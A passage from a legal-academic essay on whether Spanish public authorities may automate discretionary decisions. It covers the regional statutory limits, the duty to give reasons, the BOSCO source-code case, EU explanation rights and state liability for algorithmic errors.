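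Gardini would draw the line by the decision's purpose, whether or not the power is discretionary. Like Huergo, he distinguishes inspection from punishment, so he seems to see little risk in using AI to choose which taxpayers to inspect. Using machine learning to award a grant, a scholarship or a public job is much riskier, because it directly determines what somebody gets. For such cases he would consider excluding self-learning systems that simulate discretionary choices until certified training data are available. Otherwise, the system's output should be a proposal, which the authority puts to the people affected before an official decides.

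Gardini and Ponce reach almost the same result for the innovation grant. They differ more over rule-bound powers, where Gardini's argument is stronger. Australia's Robodebt program compared benefit payments with annual tax records and sent out large numbers of false debt notices. It followed a fixed rule, so a ban on automating discretion would not have stopped it, but a hearing before each demand might have. Gardini worries too little about inspections, though, because a shopkeeper whom a biased model selects for inspection every year loses time and sleep even if she never pays a fine.

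He also warns that broad bans encourage officials to use AI tools in secret. This is a fair objection to a total ban, but Ponce's 2024 version lets officials use AI openly as support.

### Cerrillo's moving line

In his 2026 textbook chapter, Cerrillo Martínez thinks there is probably no single answer to whether authorities may automate discretionary decisions. He argues that the precautionary principle should guide them and that the answer should depend on what AI can do as it develops. He writes that AI can currently be more efficient than people where tasks are simple or data are plentiful, but that it makes far greater errors than public employees where uncertainty is high or the data are imprecise or poor.

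He cites no measurement for this claim. It is plausible for a model like the one that scores grants, which can't ask the applicant for a missing page, but less obvious for a language model that can detect the gap and request the missing information. Officials also work from poor files, so a fair comparison would give officials and models the same files. Gardini's examples don't settle the matter, because Robodebt shows that a program can fail on a huge scale but not how officials would have done with the same records.

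Experiments also can't count errors in a discretionary decision in the narrow sense, because it has no right answer. Researchers could check whether the agency's model misread a budget or missed an attachment, but not whether it was a mistake to prefer the shipyard. Cerrillo's claim therefore makes sense for the factual and technical parts of a decision, where it is reasonable to let the limit on automation move as the technology improves, with careful testing along the way. Greater accuracy doesn't settle who should make the discretionary choice, because that is a question of authority.

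### The regional limits and the Charter of Digital Rights

In Spain, regional parliaments have gone further than the national one in setting limits. The main texts, as Cerrillo Martínez and Ponce Solé report them, use different tests:

| Text | What it keeps from full automation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Catalonia, Law 26/2010 | Acts that a program cannot adopt from objective criteria and parameters | None stated |
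| Charter of Digital Rights, 2021 (not binding) | Discretionary decisions | Legal rules may allow automation with adequate safeguards |
| Balearic Islands, Law 7/2024 | Activities that involve value judgements | None ("in no case") |
| Galicia, Law 2/2025 | Formal acts using AI that need subjective assessment or legal interpretation | The limit applies "in principle" |
| Castilla-La Mancha, Law 4/2025 | AI decisions that need subjective assessment or legal interpretation | Allowed if a person validates them |

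Only the Charter, a statement of principles that the Spanish government approved to guide public authorities, refers to discretion by name. Ponce reads the Catalan provision as confining automation to rule-bound powers, but its wording concerns the program rather than the power. Once the agency has fixed its weights and decided to count patents, it could argue that its criteria are objective, even though its choice of them was not. That argument would be harder to make in the Balearic Islands, because assessing "innovative quality" is a value judgement and the ban has no exceptions.

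The limits in Galicia and Castilla-La Mancha are wider in one respect, since they also cover legal interpretation. They could apply to a decision about whether a damp flat is "unfit", which involves no discretion in the narrow sense. But they apply only to AI, so a simple program that adds up weighted marks may fall outside them. In Castilla-La Mancha, the agency could also use the learned model if an official validated the ranking. The provision as quoted doesn't settle the practical question of how much she would have to read first.

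The Port of Barcelona adopted a more useful test in 2023. Its instructions allow automated decisions on applications only under published objective criteria, and the preamble explains that users should be able to predict the outcome before they apply. A published formula that uses countable facts could pass this test, but the learned model would fail it. A panel of experts would fail it too, but people do not want every decision to be predictable.

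At national level, article 41 sets no express limit on automating discretionary decisions. Ponce asked for one in 2024, but the amendment that Cerrillo and Velasco Rico drafted in 2025 would not single out discretionary powers. The newest limit in Cerrillo's 2026 survey is in a regional law, Castilla-La Mancha's of July 2025. The EU's AI Act does not provide a national limit either, because, as Ponce notes, its prohibitions do not depend on whether a power is discretionary. According to Gardini, many commentators nevertheless read article 41 as covering only rule-bound powers or those with little discretion. If a national agency automated the innovation grant, the article's wording would support it, but much of the profession would object.

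## Giving reasons and answering for harm

The regional agency that prefers the shipyard to the beekeeper has to explain its choice, but it does not have to prove that the choice was the best one. If the choice was unlawful and cost the beekeeper money, the agency may also have to compensate the beekeeper.

### What a statement of reasons has to contain

Article 35 of Law 39/2015, Spain's general statute on administrative procedure, lists the decisions for which authorities must state reasons. They include decisions that limit a person's rights or legitimate interests, decisions on appeals, penalties, and every exercise of a discretionary power. An authority must also give reasons when it departs from its earlier practice or from the opinion of an advisory body. The statement can be short, because the article requires only a "succinct reference" to facts and legal grounds.

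When officials give reasons for a decision, the person affected knows which fact or rule to dispute, and the appeal body or judge can check the reasoning. Having to give reasons also makes it harder for officials to decide on a whim. Díaz Díez cites Cerrillo's 2019 article, along with works by Gamero and Ponce, for the view that the duty to give reasons is essential to preventing arbitrariness.

In 2026 Cerrillo Martínez argued that an authority must explain why it reached a particular automated decision, for example by saying which data the algorithm used. He thinks this explanation goes beyond the statement of reasons and is harder to give, though he cites no provision that requires it. He had already distinguished the two in a 2021 article, which Díaz Díez quotes.

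The difference between a statement of reasons and an explanation matters even for simple programs. Suppose a letter refuses a rent subsidy because the household's income was €19,400 and the legal ceiling is €18,000. That is a good statement of reasons. An explanation would add that the program took the figure from last year's tax records and counted the wages of a son who moved out in March. The applicant needs the explanation to see what went wrong.

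### When an official can justify the result without the model

*Redefinición de las competencias de los empleados y empleadas públicas* (Mendilibar Navarro, 2023) summarises a classification by Huergo and Díaz González that helps to answer whether it matters how a model works if an official can justify the result without it. Some programs only translate a legal rule into code, such as one that accepts staff requests for leave if they fit the cases in the statute. A judge can check such a program's result "with pencil and paper" and ignore the program.

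Other programs allocate scarce places, such as hospital training posts, one after another, so each allocation changes what is left for the next candidate. Such a program adds nothing to the rules, but the result is hard to work out without it, so a court has to examine how it ran. Huergo compares the output of predictive models, which do add something to the decision, to the technical reports that an authority collects before it decides.

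That comparison matters because Law 39/2015 lets an authority use a report as its reasons if it includes the report in the decision. If a fraud score counted as a report, the benefits office could refuse an application and give "87 out of 100" as its only reason. But an engineer who reports on an unsafe wall describes the cracks and explains why they are dangerous, so another engineer can dispute the report. A score alone contains no findings or reasoning to dispute, so an official can use it to prepare a decision, by choosing which files to read first, but not to justify the decision.

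Suppose the official reads the file and finds that the applicant owns a second flat, which the statute doesn't allow. She can refuse on that ground without mentioning the score, and the applicant can answer that she sold the flat in May. How the model produced the score hardly affects whether this refusal is valid.

How the model selects files may greatly affect whether the office treats people equally. If it mostly picks files from one district, every refusal there may be correct while people with second flats elsewhere keep their benefits. Spanish courts do not normally let somebody keep an unlawful benefit because others have one too, so the applicant would probably lose her appeal. Nobody could discover the discrimination by reading the letters one at a time.

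The official's justification also has to be her own. If she saw the 87 before she opened the file, she may have read a doubtful bank transfer less charitably. A language model makes this problem worse because it can write a fluent letter with facts and legal grounds for almost any result. The letter may satisfy article 35 if the facts and the law are right, but it doesn't necessarily explain how the model reached the result.

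Díaz Díez considers, mainly under Colombian law, whether an authority may treat the reasons for an automated act as implicit in the program, state them in each case, or give none. He rejects implicit reasons, and he rejects giving none unless a statute allows it. The authority should write a document explaining why it programmed the system as it did, and then show each person the logical steps that led to their result. Officials should be able to revise the reasons when a case has a feature the designers did not foresee. If a system makes it impossible to give reasons, the authority may not use it.

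These duties suit written rules well. For a neural network, the steps would be a very long list of multiplications, so in practice the ban on such systems would provide most of the protection. The ban is right where the network's output is the only ground for refusing someone. It goes too far if it also covers a network that only puts files in order for an official who then finds her own grounds, although somebody still needs to test that network for bias.

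An official who rejects a model's advice may also have to give reasons. Capdeferro Villagrasa imagines a public tender in which a program ranks one company's bid last and predicts that the company will go bankrupt, but the authority awards it the contract anyway. Article 35 doesn't list departures from an algorithm among the decisions that need reasons. But an authority must give reasons whenever it exercises discretion, and he thinks these should include why it disregarded the program's assessment. This seems right, and it would also help record how often officials disagree with the software. But officials might follow bad advice to avoid having to explain why they rejected it, so authorities should probably require reasons for following the advice as well.

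### The BOSCO case

In the 2020 teaching text, Cerrillo i Martínez lists causes of opacity that fall into three groups: lack of access, lack of comprehension and deliberate secrecy. He warns that access is necessary but not sufficient, because the code may be useless to people who can't understand it. The BOSCO litigation was almost entirely about access and secrecy.

The BOSCO case started with people who had trouble getting the electricity discount. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) describes a woman whose application BOSCO discarded automatically. Civio had collected similar testimonies and wanted the source code to confirm them and to look for other faults. In 2018 it asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results and the code. The ministry did not reply, according to *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*, a summary by the Council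 of Transparency and Good Governance, the national body that hears complaints about access to information.

The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court's judgment in the case, records what happened next:

- **February 2019:** The Council ordered the ministry to hand over the specification, the test results and any other document that would show how the program worked, but not the source code, which it considered protected by intellectual property.
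- **December 2021:** A court in Madrid dismissed Civio's challenge. It added several grounds for secrecy, including public security and the confidentiality of decision-making.
- **April 2024:** The Audiencia Nacional, the appeal court, dismissed Civio's appeal and ordered it to pay costs.
- **September 2025:** The Supreme Court ruled for Civio and held that the government must provide the code.

The security argument came from the head of information technology at the ministry that ran BOSCO. He warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses, reach tax and social security data, and use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The Audiencia Nacional found his report conclusive. These risks are real for any government system, but they are a weak reason to keep this code secret permanently, since much security software has public code. Engineers can also keep passwords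 and connection details separate from the rules that determine who qualifies.

At the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, Civio asked the judges to release at least the part of the code that makes the decision if they would not release everything. Civio wanted to compare the conditions in that code with those in the law.

The Audiencia Nacional had a better argument about legality. It accepted the government's view that BOSCO was only a tool within a procedure that would still end in an administrative act. A court could always review that act, and the act's legality would depend on the law rather than on the software. This is the pencil-and-paper argument, and it works for a single applicant who knows her income and the income ceiling, because she can show that the refusal was wrong without reading the code.

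But the argument assumes that she knows which condition she failed and has time to appeal. It also overlooks people who believe the refusal is correct and don't appeal. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the errors Civio had found denied the discount to people entitled to it. An error of that kind affects every similar applicant, and an outsider with access to the code can find it without each of them having to appeal.

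According to Civio (2025), the Supreme Court held that neither national security nor intellectual property can absolutely limit what it called a constitutional right to public information. The passage that Cerrillo Martínez quotes is more qualified, requiring authorities to give access, "to a greater or lesser extent", to an algorithm's fundamental characteristics or its source code. Courts will therefore have to weigh the interests again in each case. They will also have to decide what the fundamental characteristics of a learned model are, since its code reveals little.

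Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, stresses that the question before the court was narrow. The judges had to decide whether the public could have the code, not whether BOSCO applied the law correctly or what the ministry owed the woman whose application it discarded. She could now read the program, or ask a programmer to read it for her, and still not know which figure it used for her income.

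In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the judgment, also treats the statement of reasons separately from the limits on access to source code, giving it its own heading as a "substantive requirement" for automated decisions. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is following up its win by preparing new requests that cite the judgment, with algorithms in social security and the public employment services among its priorities.

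### Explanations under EU law

EU law does more for the individual applicant. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company that relied on an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the customer wanted to know what that meant.

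The Court held that she could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

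This is close to what Cerrillo means by an explanation, and it addresses the lack of comprehension he described in 2020. It also shows why getting access to the code in the BOSCO case was only part of the answer, because the EU Court considers code insufficient as an explanation for an individual. The right covers public authorities as well as companies. But it applies only to automated decisions within the meaning of article 22, so an authority can dispute it when an official signed the refusal and says she reached her own decision.

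Knowing what would have changed the result is useful to an applicant, but it is not a legal ground for the decision. For example, she might correctly be told that the model would have scored her 40 instead of 87 if she had applied in the morning. This would help her understand the refusal, but it would also give her a strong reason to appeal, because the time of day does not legally justify refusing her.

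Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people affected by some of the signed decisions can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so a person could still ask for an explanation of the fraud score's role even though an official signed the decision.

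BOSCO would probably fall outside article 86 because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Someone refused through such a program has to rely on the data-protection rules and article 35.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them. The proposal did not postpone article 86, but an authority might argue that the right has little effect until the classification rules apply.

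### When the authority has to pay

An explanation may show the applicant that the refusal was wrong, but it doesn't compensate her for a winter without the discount. To get compensation, she has to claim under articles 32 to 34 of Law 40/2015, which govern public liability. She has to show that the operation of a public service caused her actual harm, that the harm can be valued in money, and that it affects her individually or as a member of a group.

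She does not have to prove fault, because the authority is liable whether the service worked normally or abnormally. The main exceptions are force majeure and harm that the law obliges people to bear, such as paying a tax they owe. Capdeferro therefore sees no difference in principle between a decision that follows an algorithm and one that an official reached alone.

Although liability does not depend on fault, the statute provides that the annulment of a decision does not by itself give a right to compensation, and Spanish courts have often refused it where the authority had acted in a reasonable and reasoned way. The statement of reasons can therefore also help an authority defend itself against a compensation claim. An office that can show how it weighed an ambiguous lease has some defence even if a judge later disagrees with it, whereas one that only followed a score will find it harder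 to show that it reasoned at all.

Private companies design many of these systems, so somebody also has to work out where the mistake came from. Capdeferro distinguishes misuse by the authority from a programming error, and adds a less obvious case in which a well-designed program works correctly but applies discriminatory criteria that the authority supplied. The applicant should not have to identify the source of the mistake before she is paid. The refusal is the authority's own act, so it makes sense for her to claim against the authority and for the authority to recover the money from its contractor where the contract and the facts allow.

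An exception in Article 34 could matter more for AI. An authority does not have to compensate harm from facts or circumstances that nobody could have foreseen or avoided, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Parliament introduced the rule in 1999, after litigation over patients infected with a virus through blood transfusions before laboratories could test for it. It is unclear whether the exception would also cover harm from a model whose errors nobody can explain.

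In most cases it shouldn't be able to. Developers measure a model's error rate before anyone uses it, even if nobody can predict which applicants it will get wrong. If the test report gives an error rate of 1 per cent, the authority knew that about one decision in a hundred would be wrong. It could also have avoided many of those errors by having officials check the refusals or by choosing a simpler program. A benefits office can nearly always ask a person to read the file, whereas the hospital often had no other blood to give a patient.

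The exception is more plausible for a type of failure that was new to science, such as a way of manipulating a model that no researcher had yet described. Even then, the test is what experts knew, not what the authority had found out, so an authority that bought a model without asking for the test results could hardly rely on its own ignorance.

Harm can also follow when an official ignores an algorithm. Capdeferro gives the example of an inspector who ignores an automatic alert that a subsidy file probably contains serious irregularities. If the authority loses money, it could start proceedings against him under article 36, but only if he acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Whether he was grossly negligent should depend heavily on how accurate the alerts are, since ignoring them looks careless if nine out of ten are right but may be sensible if false alarms are frequent.

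The victim may also be a member of the public. Spanish police use VioGén, a system for monitoring cases of gender violence. If officers ignored a warning from such a system and a woman was then attacked, she could claim against the state under article 32 without proving gross negligence. She would still have to show that protection would probably have prevented the attack, and the ignored warning would be important evidence.

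### Two thousand wrong decisions

In the 2026 chapter, Cerrillo Martínez warns that faulty design or poor data can cause widespread harm, because one automated system may make decisions about a very large number of people. He tells authorities to prevent such errors but does not set out a liability regime for them. The later works discussed here that cite his 2019 article do not attribute a position on liability to it.

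Such a regime would have to deal with cases like the following invented one. A program decides 200,000 applications for a €300 heating allowance and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Of these 2,000 applicants, 500 wrongly receive the allowance and 1,500 are wrongly refused it. Those 1,500 lose €450,000 in total. If only 60 of them appeal and win, the authority pays €18,000 and keeps the remaining €432,000.

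A hundred officials who each decided 2,000 files with the same error rate would also make 2,000 mistakes, but their mistakes would vary and be spread fairly widely. The program's mistakes may have a single cause, such as misreading foreign pensions. If 5,000 applicants have a foreign pension and all 1,500 wrongful refusals are in that group, the program wrongly refuses 30 per cent of them while its overall accuracy is still 99 per cent.

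A single cause also makes the harm easier to repair, since whoever finds the fault can search the records for everyone it affected. Under the ordinary rules, however, an applicant generally has one month to appeal to the authority and one year to claim compensation, and both periods may end before anybody notices the problem with foreign pensions. Law 39/2015 allows an authority to revoke its own unfavourable decisions, so the office could reopen all 1,500 refusals when the first successful appeal reveals the fault, though the provision does not expressly require it to.
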